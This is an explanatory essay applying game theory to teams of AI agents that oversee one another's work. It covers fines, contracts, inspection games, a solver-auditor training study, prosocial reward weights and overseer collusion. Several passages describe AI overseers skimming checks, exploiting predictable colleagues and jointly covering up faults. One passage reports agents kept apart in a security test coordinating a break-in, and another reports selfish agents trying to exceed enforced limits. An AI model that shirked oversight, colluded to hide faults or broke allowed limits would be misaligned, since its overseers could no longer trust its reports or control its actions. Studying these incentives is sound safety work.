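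Under mediation, agents can hand their decision to a third party that has published what it will do in every case. Suppose the mediator will check on behalf of all five agents if all five delegate, and otherwise will skip on behalf of those that did. If the other four have delegated, an agent gets 2 by joining them and 0 by staying out and skipping. If some of the others have stayed out, joining changes nothing. So an agent never loses by delegating, even if the game is played only once. The agents have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the mediator needs control over whether the agents do their checks.

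The plan is brittle, because a single agent that fails to delegate stops all the checks. The mediator could instead go ahead with only four agents. But then each of the four gets 1.4 and the one that stayed out gets 2.4, so every agent would prefer to be the one that stays out.

A contract changes the payoffs directly by having the agents pay one another depending on what they do. Suppose the five agree that whoever skips a check pays the other four 0.125 each. Skipping then gains an agent 0.4 but costs it 0.5, so they all check and nobody pays. If only one skipped check in ten is detected, the total payment has to be at least 4, as with the company's fine.

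If the contract binds only the agents that sign it, one agent can refuse, let the other four check, and collect 2.4, so the contract should take effect only if all five accept. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player commits to unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts also require proof of who did what, someone to enforce the payments, and a currency that the agents value. Token credits would do little to motivate an agent that already has more tokens than it can use.

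Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The outcome is sustained in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which the players would actually carry out their threats. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires the fuller record. The proofs rely on the grim trigger, a strategy in which everyone follows the agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then all players return to the equilibrium they like less.

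The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but there is still a bad one in which all five agents skip every check and reject any contract offered. Language models also handled some of the mechanisms much better than others.

### Paying an auditor

The calculations for fines and contracts took the probability of detection as given. But someone has to look for skipped checks, and if that is another agent whose own resources are used up by looking, it will look only as often as it benefits from doing so. Suppose the company appoints an auditor to re-read changes that a worker agent has approved. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

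The worker gains *g* by skimming a change instead of reading it, but receives a larger penalty, *F*, if the auditor re-reads that change. The auditor loses *c* by re-reading a change, but receives a larger reward, *B*, if it catches the worker skimming.

There is no stable pair of fixed choices. If the worker always reads carefully, the auditor saves its effort and stops re-reading. The worker then starts to skim, which makes re-reading profitable again, which makes the worker careful again. In the only equilibrium both choose at random. Let *a* be the probability of an audit and *v* the probability that the worker skims. The worker is willing to leave its choice to chance only if skimming gains exactly what it costs on average, and the same goes for the auditor and re-reading:

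*g* = *aF*, so *a* = *g*/*F*

*vB* = *c*, so *v* = *c*/*B*.

The penalty on the worker affects only the audit rate. The violation rate depends entirely on what the auditor pays and earns. The table shows the results for *g* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.

| Penalty on the worker (*F*) | Reward for a catch (*B*) | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 10% |

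When the company doubles the penalty, the worker skims less at first. The auditor then finds little and keeps cutting back on audits until skimming is worthwhile again. They settle at the point where the worker skims just often enough to make auditing worthwhile. The political scientist George Tsebelis published an analysis of this kind in 1990, titled *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

This is consistent with the calculation for fines, which assumed that the company re-read a fixed share of changes whatever it found. If the company can commit its auditor to checking a random 20% of changes, any penalty above 2 will keep the worker honest. Heavier penalties fail only when the auditor is free to check fewer changes as the worker improves, as an overseer with its own task to return to would be.

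A larger reward for catches also has problems, because an auditor paid only for catches earns nothing from an honest worker. If it could announce its audit rate in advance, it would do best to set a rate just low enough that the worker keeps skimming. *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, a 2004 paper by Luciano Andreozzi, examines this problem in the inspection game.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

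In May 2026, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues applied the inspection game to a pair of AI agents in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a more thorough review, such as a debate between models. The solver's violation is a persuasive but wrong answer, which it gains from because training on human ratings can reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training on a reward makes a behaviour more likely, so their argument does not require a model that thinks about its rewards.

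Their version of the game also charges the auditor for challenging a good answer. With a charge *h*, the share of bad answers becomes (*c* + *h*)/(*B* + *h*). If an audit costs 1 and a catch earns 5, a charge of 1 raises that share from 20% to 33%. A company that punishes its overseers for false alarms should expect more missed faults.

Errors in the review weaken deterrence, just as mistaken fines do. If the review condemns 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, the auditor has to submit answers about 1.7 times as often to deter the solver as much as it would with an error-free review. Too large a reward can also make auditing profitable when there is nothing to find. If the review wrongly condemns 5% of good answers and the auditor is not charged for challenging the other 95%, the auditor profits from challenging every answer once the reward exceeds 20 times the cost of an audit.

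The person in charge would like an honest solver and an idle auditor, since audits cost money. As in the game with the worker, that pair is not an equilibrium. But models in training change a little with each update rather than jumping to their best reply, so a trainer who keeps adjusting the rewards may be able to hold them near a point they would otherwise leave. Agarwal and colleagues do this with a controller that repeatedly picks one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have worked well recently.

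They tested it on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor sees the problem and the program, and either accepts the program or writes one test that it expects the program to fail. The controller gives 1 point for a correct program that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, 0.1 for a refusal to answer, −0.3 for a false accusation and −1 for an undetected error.

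At the start, 62% of all the solver's responses were wrong programs. After 80 cycles of training with adjustable rewards, this fell to 29%. It was still 61% and 60% with two different sets of fixed rewards, and 62% when a solver was trained alone for the same amount of time. Adding the auditor therefore made almost no difference when the rewards were fixed. When a solver was trained alone but rewarded for declining, it ended up declining nearly every problem.

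The results on new problems were mixed. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the solver trained with adjustable rewards gave wrong programs 57% of the time, against 84% for one fixed-reward version. The programs it submitted were right more often than those of any of the other models. But it declined so many problems that it solved fewer than that fixed-reward version, and by the researchers' own scoring it did worse than the untrained model.

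Each figure comes from a single training run, and programming work is unusually easy to check because anyone can run the program. The experiment also compares adjustable rewards with fixed ones, so it does not test whether a heavier penalty on the solver leaves the error rate unchanged, a prediction that for AI agents still rests on the theory.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a rule that does not depend on how diligent the auditor is. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, and neither agent knows in advance which answers the judge will see. When the judge finds an error that the auditor let through, both agents are penalized, so the auditor can no longer rely on silence to avoid a penalty. This is the same fixed rate of re-reading that made fines work, but applied to the overseer as well. The rule requires a judge that is better than the auditor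 and has time to spare.

With several auditors, free-riding becomes a problem again. Auditors also raise duplicate alarms and follow one another in raising false ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest paying auditors for complaints that help reach a correct verdict and charging them for needless ones, but concede that it may be hard to tell which complaints were informative.

### Changing the size of the team

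A company can also decide how many agents to employ. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies this choice together with pay. The company sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output,

*y* = Σ*e*ᵢ + noise,

where *e*ᵢ is agent *i*'s effort. The variance of the noise is *G*(*n*)σ², and *G* grows more than proportionally with the number of agents, *n*. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus *b* for every unit of *y*.

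Despite Holmstrom's theorem, Ray's company could pay every agent the full value of its extra output, because it can set the fixed sum below zero and in effect charge the agents for joining. The obstacle here is risk. Noise makes pay unpredictable, and the agents want compensation for that. If a unit of output sells for *P*, the best rate of pay is

*b* = *P*/(1 + *rc*·*G*(*n*)σ²),

where *r* measures how much an agent dislikes variable pay and *c* how costly effort is. Without noise, *b* equals *P*, and every agent receives the full value of what it adds. The noisier the measure, the lower the rate of pay and the less the agents do.

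If a company can choose *n* as well as the rate of pay, and *G* is a power of *n*, the best rate does not depend on the noise in its measurements, so poor measurements are not a reason to weaken incentives. When *G* grows with the square of *n*, for instance, the company should pay half the price of a unit. If the variance of the noise quadruples, it should keep that rate and halve the team.

Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly an AI agent itself, which can spend resources to make the measure more precise. The supervisor is as self-interested as the others, and the company cannot see how hard it works. The company also pays it according to *y*. More supervision does not raise the supervisor's expected pay, but it makes both the supervisor's and the workers' pay steadier. The supervisor therefore has a self-interested reason to do some of the monitoring that everyone would prefer to leave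 to others.

Such a supervisor is worth hiring when measurement is moderately noisy. If the measure is precise, a simple automatic monitor is enough, and if it is very noisy, getting the supervisor to improve it costs too much. When *G* grows with the square of *n*, the supervisor is worth hiring only if it lets the company run a team more than twice as large.

Software agents may not dislike variable pay. Ray suggests that a very low payoff might use up an agent's budget and shut it down, which would give it a reason to avoid risk. A supervisor that didn't mind risk would do no monitoring, since steadier pay is all it gains from the work. The main results also assume identical agents, and the paper doesn't test them on real agents. But the advice to keep teams small where results are hard to measure agrees with the volunteer's dilemma, in which extra overseers made an unanswered alarm more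 likely.

### Paying for alerts

Companies that defend their networks against hackers have long faced a similar problem. Many run intrusion detection systems, programs that watch for signs of an attack. An attack in several steps may look harmless from any one network, and a company that is hit early could warn the others. Engineers have therefore designed detectors that help one another.

*A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Zhu, Fung and colleagues, 2010) describes a design in which a detector that cannot confidently classify an alert consults other detectors one at a time. It gives more weight to those with a good record, and updates these records by sending test messages from time to time. It stops when another opinion is unlikely to prevent enough harm from missed attacks and false alarms to justify asking for it. A company could similarly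 plant faulty changes to measure how often its five agents catch them, without waiting for real faults.

Zhu and colleagues account for the burden each consultation puts on the detector that asks, but they assume the others will answer. In practice, companies are reluctant to share. Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues (2019), in *TRIDEnT*, describe what a self-interested operator gains by keeping its alerts to itself. It prevents competitors from profiting from its spending on detection, saves the staff and equipment that sharing requires, avoids the risk of breaking the law by passing on protected data, and gives attackers no clues about where its defences are. The operator also can't be sure that what it gets in return for sharing will be any good. They note that free-riding is the Nash equilibrium in many formal models of the problem.

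One proposal is a market for security alerts. A company advertises a stream of alerts, listing its price and the kinds of attack and network it covers. A buyer makes an offer, which the seller may refuse, for instance if the buyer is a rival it distrusts. If the seller accepts, the alerts go directly to the buyer, which pays for each one as it arrives. The market runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company controls, so no competitor has to trust another to run it.

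The design supplies much of what a reputation system requires. A company must destroy some cryptocurrency to join, which makes it expensive to escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name. Buyers rate sellers on the ledger. Because rating takes effort and benefits other people, each buyer leaves a deposit and gets it back only after submitting its ratings. One of these ratings comes after the stream has closed, so a seller cannot earn a good rating and then lower its quality.

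Alexopoulos and colleagues test the idea on a game between two companies. In each round a company may suffer an attack, and it can prepare for one at a cost. Attacks come in bursts, because each company faces a high probability of attack if either was attacked in the last round, and a low probability otherwise. A company knows whether it was attacked, but it has to pay to learn whether the other was.

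Suppose the two probabilities are 10% and 50%, an attack on an unprepared company costs 10, and preparing costs 3. A company was attacked two rounds ago but not in the last round. The other company had a 50% chance of being attacked in the last round, so the first company now faces an average risk of 30%. Preparing and not preparing both cost it 3 on average.

The company could instead buy the information and pay a price *s* only if the news is bad. Half the time the news is good, the risk is 10%, and the company goes unprepared at an expected cost of 1. The other half of the time it pays *s* plus 3 to prepare. Its average cost is 2 + *s*/2, so buying is worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than 2. The seller will charge 2 and profit if disclosing the attack costs it less than that. The conditions for a purchase keep recurring, so two companies with no goodwill towards each other will trade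 information indefinitely.

The game assumes that the seller is honest, though a seller that earns money only from bad news has a motive to invent some. The ratings are meant to deal with this, but the deposit ensures only that buyers submit ratings, not that they are accurate. As one remedy, Alexopoulos and colleagues mention paying a rater when the next buyer's rating agrees with its own. They are less confident about buyers that resell alerts. A reseller profits from other companies' detection work without doing any, and may pass sensitive information to people the original seller would have refused. Marking the alerts would not help, because a reseller could easily find and remove the marks.

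Cost does not seem to be the obstacle, since setting up a stream on the prototype cost less than one euro at September 2018 prices. But the prototype was never tried with real companies, so there is no evidence that payment would overcome their fear of exposing their defences.

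## The case that planning and concern for others can sustain cooperation

Fines, ratings and payments change what an agent receives for checking. Another approach is to change how the agent decides. It might check because it foresees how its colleagues will react if it stops, or because it gives some weight to what happens to them.

### One reward or five

Planning researchers commonly use one of two models when several agents each see only part of a system. In a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), the agents share one reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state of the system and *a* is the list of all the agents' actions. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent *i* has its own reward function, *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*).

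If developers give all five agents the same objective and a common reward, the effort of checking reduces the reward they all share, not just the checker's own. The remaining problem is coordination, because each agent sees only part of the system.

The common-reward model suits a fleet with one owner, such as warehouse robots, but it leaves out the conflict that makes shared oversight difficult. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, start with the example of a self-driving car that shares the road with human drivers and cars running other companies' software. It has to plan for its own reward without knowing how the others will drive. Computing a Nash equilibrium is of limited use because there may be several, and the other drivers may not be following any of them.

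Zhu and Lin treat each co-player's strategy, or type, as a hidden part of the state. The agent starts with a belief about everyone's type, revises it after each action it observes, and plans based on the types it thinks likely. This turns a game with many players into a single-agent planning problem. An older framework, the interactive POMDP, also tracks what the co-players believe, but these nested beliefs soon require too much computation.

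### How HOP chooses an action

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid nested beliefs in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*. Their algorithm, HOP, estimates each co-player's goal, uses it to predict that co-player's actions, and searches for its own best action.

The designers first list the possible goals. For an overseer these might be to read changes or to leave them to others. HOP keeps a belief *b*(*g*), the probability that a co-player has goal *g*. When the co-player takes action *a* in state *s*, HOP applies Bayes' rule:

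new *b*(*g*) = *b*(*g*) · Pr(*a* | *s*, *g*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the payments agent thinks it 50% likely that the reporting agent means to read a change. The reporting agent then opens the file, which readers do 80% of the time and shirkers 20% of the time. The belief rises to 80%. If the reporting agent next opens the test results, and the odds are the same, it rises to 94%. HOP gets these odds from a neural network that it trains on earlier games to predict what a co-player with a given goal will do.

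Between one episode of the game and the next, HOP adjusts the belief it will start from:

new starting belief = α · old starting belief + (1 − α) · *I*,

where *I* is 1 if the co-player pursued that goal in the last episode and 0 if it did not. When HOP met unfamiliar co-players, α was 0.95. A 90% belief that a colleague reads changes would fall to 85.5% after one skipped check and to 54% after ten in a row. Both kinds of update proved useful. Without the adjustment between episodes, HOP did badly against co-players whose goals never changed, because it had to work them out afresh each time. Without the updates within an episode, it did badly against co-players that kept switching.

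To choose an action, HOP randomly draws a goal for each co-player according to its beliefs. It then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves, explores the promising ones further and records how well each first move turned out. HOP repeats this for five or eight draws of goals, with 200 simulations per draw, and usually takes the action with the best average result. A second network learns from these searches to guide later ones, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

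HOP maximises only its own reward, so when it cooperates, it does so because it expects to gain.

### What the 2024 tests established

The test closest to oversight is a snowdrift game. Four agents move around a grid with six snowdrifts and cannot communicate. When an agent clears a drift, all four receive 6 points, and whoever cleared it loses 4. An agent that works alone therefore gains 2 points, while the others gain 6 each. Raising an alarm creates the same volunteer's dilemma.

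Four copies of HOP that trained together came close to the maximum of 30 points each. Huang and colleagues then placed single agents with three unfamiliar co-players for 2,400 steps and scored them on the last 600. In the table, 0 is the lowest score among the algorithms they compared, and 1 is the score of an agent that had trained at length against the same co-players. The selfish learner is A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the prosocial learner is A3C trained on the group's average reward. The last column shows a version of HOP that predicts actions without inferring goals.

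| Three co-players | HOP | Selfish learner | Prosocial learner | HOP without goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clear drifts | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Never clear drifts | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Act at random | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Selfish learners | 0.39 | – | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Prosocial learners | 0.65 | 0.52 | – | 0.55 |

HOP did best in every row but the first, where the other three always clear drifts. The best response there is to leave the work to them, and HOP was slow to do so. When nobody else would clear drifts, HOP was much better than the selfish learner at doing the work itself.

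Huang and colleagues also tested two stag hunts, in which one agent can catch a hare worth 1 point, but catching a stag worth 10 takes at least two. HOP again did best against nearly all co-players. Some of the prosocial learners never learned that hunting produced the reward, because each received a share of what the others caught. This is another example of how shared rewards can make agents lazy.

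Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, which limits what the results imply for the five overseers. In both games, an agent's best move depends on what the others do, so a good model of its co-players is valuable. In the overseers' public goods game, an agent gets 0.4 more by skipping the check, regardless of what the others do. According to Huang and colleagues' analysis, a mistake about a co-player's goal affects HOP's choice in proportion to *T* + *S* − *R* − *P*. When each check adds 3 units, that sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 2 − 0 = 0, so HOP would skip the check however accurate its beliefs about the other overseers were. When the benefit arrives only if all five check, the sum is −3, and an accurate belief can decide whether the platform stays up.

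HOP agents could also cooperate at another agent's expense. In one stag hunt, the researchers gave one of three agents a much larger share of any joint catch. The other two moved back and forth until the favored agent misjudged where they were going, then caught a stag without it.

### Looking ahead to a partner's reaction

A self-interested planner has reason to check in the public goods game if its choice today affects what its colleagues do tomorrow. Suppose all five agents are checking, and the payments agent plans two days ahead. It believes the reporting agent will skip tomorrow if the payments agent skips today. The other three will check regardless.

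If the payments agent considers only today, it skips, because skipping gives it 2.4 and checking gives it 2. If it considers both days, it does better by checking today. Skipping both days gives it 2.4 today and 1.8 tomorrow, when only three agents check, for a total of 4.2, while checking today and skipping tomorrow gives it 2 + 2.4 = 4.4.

The better plan still includes skipping the check tomorrow. But a planner that repeats the calculation every morning finds each time that it should check today and skip tomorrow, so it never skips as long as there is always another day.

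The result depends on how sure the agent is of a reaction. If the reporting agent reacts with probability *r*, skipping on both days gives 4.8 − 0.6*r*, which is less than 4.4 only if *r* is above two-thirds. If all four colleagues would react, *r* only has to be above 17%. If they notice only one skipped check in ten, even four colleagues are not enough. For skipping to be the worse choice, the reaction would then have to last longer and the planner would have to look further ahead.

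Many planners could not find this reason to check. HOP samples a goal for each co-player and holds it fixed during the search, so in its simulations a colleague whose goal is to read changes keeps that goal however often HOP skips. Zhu and Lin assume that co-players ignore history and do not learn, which they call a strong assumption. Both kinds of planner would calculate that the payments agent gets 4.8 for skipping twice. A designer could avoid this problem by including yesterday's checks in the state, so that "checks if everyone checked yesterday" becomes a possible type.

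The assumption does make planning more manageable. Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on a task in which an agent must cross a grid without colliding with others whose destinations it doesn't know. Their tests used two to 50 agents. The planners that computed most carefully did best in small cases but became unusable as the number of agents grew. A very simple planner did well in most cases. It considers every move the others could make, rules out any of its own that could lead to a collision, and takes the shortest remaining route. The equivalent overseer would read every change unless it had proof that a colleague had already done so. It would waste some effort but wouldn't need to guess anyone's intentions.

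*Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (Phan, 2021) describes a planner that accounts for other agents' reactions as it searches. The method adapts LOLA, a technique for agents that learn by small adjustments. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. A LOLA learner also estimates how its adjustment will change the other agent's next adjustment. Phan's planner simulates every agent as a LOLA learner at each point in its search tree.

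In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these planners cooperated more than pairs using either of two ordinary kinds of tree search. They also did better as a group in a game where up to seven predators hunted two prey and any predator too far from a catch lost a point. Some of that advantage came from waiting near the prey until others arrived, and a group that caught nothing still outscored one that made catches while many members were too far away. Overseers that waited in the same way would leave changes unread. The extra computation grew quickly with the number of agents. All players in each game used the same algorithm, so Phan did not test what happens when an opponent-aware planner meets one that tries to exploit it.

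More recent work relies less on hand-built models of the co-player. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) has a language model read the history of a repeated game and draw one likely strategy for its opponent. The agent then simulates several strategies of its own and plays the most successful. It can foresee retaliation if the possible opponent strategies include ones that retaliate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a wide variety of co-players, without building in assumptions about how co-players learn. The models learn to work out a good reply during the game, and the researchers present this as a route to cooperation among self-interested agents.

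An agent can also set up situations that reveal a partner's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot steers a game towards the points where a person's next move will be most informative. An overseer could learn more about a colleague by leaving it alone with a tedious change than by watching it handle an easy one.

### Giving weight to what happens to others

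Planning gives an agent no reason to check if nobody will notice a skipped check. Concern for others can. Suppose agent *i* maximises

*u*ᵢ + λ · (the sum of the other agents' payoffs),

where *u*ᵢ is its own payoff and λ is the weight it gives to everyone else's. At λ = 0 it is selfish, and at λ = 1 a colleague's gain counts as much as its own.

Making a check costs an agent 0.4 on balance and gives each of the other four 0.6, or 2.4 in total. Checking is worthwhile when

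2.4λ ≥ 0.4, or λ ≥ 1/6.

This holds whatever the other agents do and however likely detection is. The threshold rises with group size, but it is only 0.26 with ten agents and never exceeds 1/3, because even in a huge group a check produces three times the value of what the agent gives up to perform it.

With a small weight, agents still put in too little effort, as in Holmstrom's teams, and only λ = 1 removes this problem completely. At λ = 1/6, an agent counts only a third of what its effort is worth to the group, so it will do the check but stop reading too soon.

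An agent needs more concern for others to penalise shirkers than to do its own checks. In the earlier example, an agent gave up 1 unit to penalise a shirker and restored one check, leaving itself 0.4 worse off. The other four agents gain 2.4 from that check, but the shirker is one of them and gives up 1 unit to do it, so their net gain is 1.4. The penalty is therefore worthwhile to the agent only if λ is at least 0.29, or higher if it also counts the penalty as a loss to the shirker. An agent with a weight of 0.2 would do its own checks but leave sanctions to others.

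### Combining contracts with prosocial agents

Huang, Tharas and colleagues argued in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (May 2026) that contracts among selfish agents have gaps that concern for others is needed to fill. A contract can depend only on what someone can verify, so if it is based on a log of checks, it must treat careful and hasty reading alike.

They define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the best possible total payoff and the best total that selfish agents reach in equilibrium under a given contract. They prove that the gap is above zero for every available contract if each one leaves some circumstances in which no outcome with the best total payoff is an equilibrium. This condition assumes most of the conclusion, so the important question is how often it holds. It holds in a social dilemma when an agent can defect without leaving evidence, or when the gain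 from defecting exceeds the largest possible penalty, and overseers could face both problems.

Agents with a large enough λ close the gap, because the best outcome is then an equilibrium even where the contract is silent. (Huang, Tharas and colleagues apply their λ to the total payoff, including the agent's own, so the threshold for the five overseers would be 1/5 on their scale.)

They tested the argument on five language models in 27,000 one-off games, each with two players and a short story about a dilemma in AI safety. In the harder version, each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort, but contracts could not mention effort. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated one that nobody would enforce, and some negotiated one that a separate model turned into a program that imposed fines, transferred points or overrode moves. The table gives the share of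 prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort in which the pair reached the best total result.

| Instruction to both players | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish players chose to cooperate 82% of the time, but many then put in low effort. When effort was not part of the game, their shortfall dropped from 60 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 16. Both results fit the theory.

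The middle row fits less well with the claim that contracts are not enough. Models that had agreed on an unenforced contract, with no instruction to care about the group, reached the best result 89% of the time, including the high effort that the contract could not require. They may have cared about keeping an agreement, or they may have just followed instructions, since the researchers' sample prompt for an unenforced contract includes an instruction to honour the commitment.

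The bottom row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The prosocial instruction corresponds to an unlimited λ, which is the common-reward model as a prompt. The near-perfect scores show that models can follow such an instruction, but not that a model with a weight of 1/6 would keep checking as the cost rose.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from games with no contract, no hidden effort and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and 0 for GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. By these estimates, only GPT-4o would do its share of the checking unprompted.

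Another experiment had five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month, so together they could take 50 tons a month without depleting the stock, or 600 tons over the full 12 months. The stock collapsed if it fell below 5 tons. The researchers varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five and ran 900 games, half of them with an unpredictable growth rate.

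Going from no prosocial agents to five raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. An unenforced contract added only about 30 tons. Even when a program would stop them, selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds. Enforced contracts added nothing, and when growth was predictable they lowered the catch by 28 tons, because the agents set limits that were far too strict and rarely revised them. Good rules therefore also depend on agents that can write them, which contract theory assumes.

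A single selfish agent could make the fishery collapse, and it did better than the others when it had no rival exploiters.

### Better planners as better exploiters

The skills that help an agent foresee retaliation also help it find colleagues that won't retaliate. *SAGE* (2026), a method for playing games with language models, gives an example from Goofspiel, in which players bid numbered cards for prizes. For a prize worth 1, the equilibrium strategy would usually bid 1. The model assigns a 99.9% probability to its opponent always bidding the prize's value, so it bids 2 and wins. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) bases its planning method on identifying and exploiting an opponent's strategy. An overseer known to read every change is just as predictable, and a selfish colleague with a good model of its co-players would leave the reading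 to it.

The λ estimates offer a hint of this. GPT-4o, the only model with a clearly positive weight, was also the only one of the five in the study that does not reason at length before answering. But it was the oldest too, and it differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning.

Planning serves whatever objective an agent has, so a concerned agent that plans well should also be better at helping. It could work out which changes its colleagues are likely to miss and read those. The objection is strongest for mixed groups, where concern can weaken the threat that keeps a selfish planner checking. Suppose four agents have a λ above 1/6 and the fifth is selfish. In any given round, the four do better by checking, whatever the fifth does. If they threaten to stop checking when it skips, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off by their own standards, unless stopping for a while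 would bring the fifth agent back. A selfish agent that models them accurately may conclude that they will keep checking, and so skip its own checks.

Fines don't have this weakness, because nobody has to stop checking to impose one. A group of mostly concerned overseers may therefore still need sanctions for the few members that are unconcerned. It may also need either a company willing to impose those sanctions or members with a weight well above 1/6.

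### Whether concern would last

In the example, each team writes its own agent's instructions. If all five agents are prosocial, a team that deletes the prosocial instruction from its agent's prompt gains 0.4 a round, and the other four teams lose 0.6 each. The teams now face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents did. Huang, Tharas and colleagues prove that in strict dilemmas every agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect, but a single team can do even better by making its own agent selfish.

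Competition could therefore favor either selfish or prosocial agents. If each team keeps whichever version of its agent earned more, selfish versions will replace prosocial ones until no agent checks. If the company instead compares whole groups, it will keep the prosocial group, whose members earn 2 each rather than 0.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for a prosocial weight before agreeing to work together. A team that removed the weight would then lose its partners. If the weight is a line in a prompt, it is easy to inspect but also easy to change afterward. The researchers also mention training the weight into the model or strengthening the internal features that represent it, which would make it harder for a team to remove and probably harder for other agents to verify.

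Further training might also reduce the weight an agent gives to others. This is an open question, because none of these experiments took prosocial language models and trained them further on individual rewards. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on which partners the agent trains with. If its partners check whatever happens, the agent earns 0.4 more each time it skips a check, so reinforcement learning will strengthen skipping. It may earn more by checking if its partners react to what it does. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from training on individual rewards when the co-players were diverse, so a developer that wants an overseer to keep checking should be careful about training it only with reliable partners.

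## The case that cooperation among overseers is itself a risk

Repeated dealings and concern for colleagues both give the five agents a reason to do their checks, but may also give them a reason to protect one another. When a bad change takes down the platform and the logistics team asks how it got through review, agents that depend on each other's goodwill may all give the same vague answer. Even if unplanned, this is collusion when it defeats the purpose of the checks their teams assigned them.

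*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a security test coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Good and bad cooperation in the same team

The problem is familiar from police work. An officer who reports a partner for taking a bribe may get no help from that partner in the next dangerous situation. *Interactions across multiple games* (Bendor, Bolte and colleagues, 2026) models teams like this. From time to time a team faces either a "good game", in which cooperation among its members benefits society, or a "bad game", in which it does harm. In both games the members gain from cooperating, but each is tempted not to.

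For the five overseers, the good game is checking changes and the bad game is keeping quiet about a colleague's carelessness. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a change needs checking on a given day, *c*₁ what each agent gains when all five check rather than none, and *d*₁ what an agent gains by skipping while the others check. Let *p*₂, *c*₂ and *d*₂ be the same quantities for a cover-up. Here *d*₂ is what an agent gains by telling the truth while the others keep quiet.

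An agent that breaks ranks in either game loses its colleagues' cooperation in both. By the reasoning behind the grim trigger, the agents can sustain checks and cover-ups together if

the larger of *d*₁ and *d*₂ ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · (*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂),

and they can sustain checks without cover-ups if

*d*₁ ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · *p*₁*c*₁.

Bendor and colleagues assume that a team settles on the equilibrium that is best for its members, so the team will cover up whenever the first condition holds.

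This example uses the earlier payoffs for checking (*c*₁ = 2 and *d*₁ = 0.4) and assumes that a change needs checking on half of all days. On another quarter of days, a team asks about a fault, and each agent is 2 units better off if all five keep quiet. The table shows how much weight the agents must give to the future.

| Gain from telling the truth (*d*₂) | Smallest δ for checks | Smallest δ for cover-ups |
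|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

When an agent gains only 0.2 from telling the truth, any team that checks also covers up. With δ between 0.21 and 0.29, the agents check only because they would also lose their colleagues' silence if they skipped, so a company that stopped the cover-ups would lose the checks too. When the gain from telling the truth is 3, agents with δ between 0.29 and 0.67 check and tell the truth.

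(Bendor and colleagues also assume that a team does worse when only some members cooperate than when none do. The public goods game breaks this assumption, but the thresholds for all five to cooperate stay the same.)

### When regrouping the team helps

A company can lower its agents' effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − *r*) by splitting up the team and regrouping its agents with probability *r* each day. Agents with δ = 0.9 would cover up in every row of the table. When telling the truth gains 3, the company can prevent this by regrouping on 26% to 68% of days. If it regroups less often, the cover-ups continue, and if it regroups more often, the checks stop too. It also has to choose the days at random, because agents that know which day is their last together have no reason to cooperate on that day, and therefore no reason to cooperate on the days before it.

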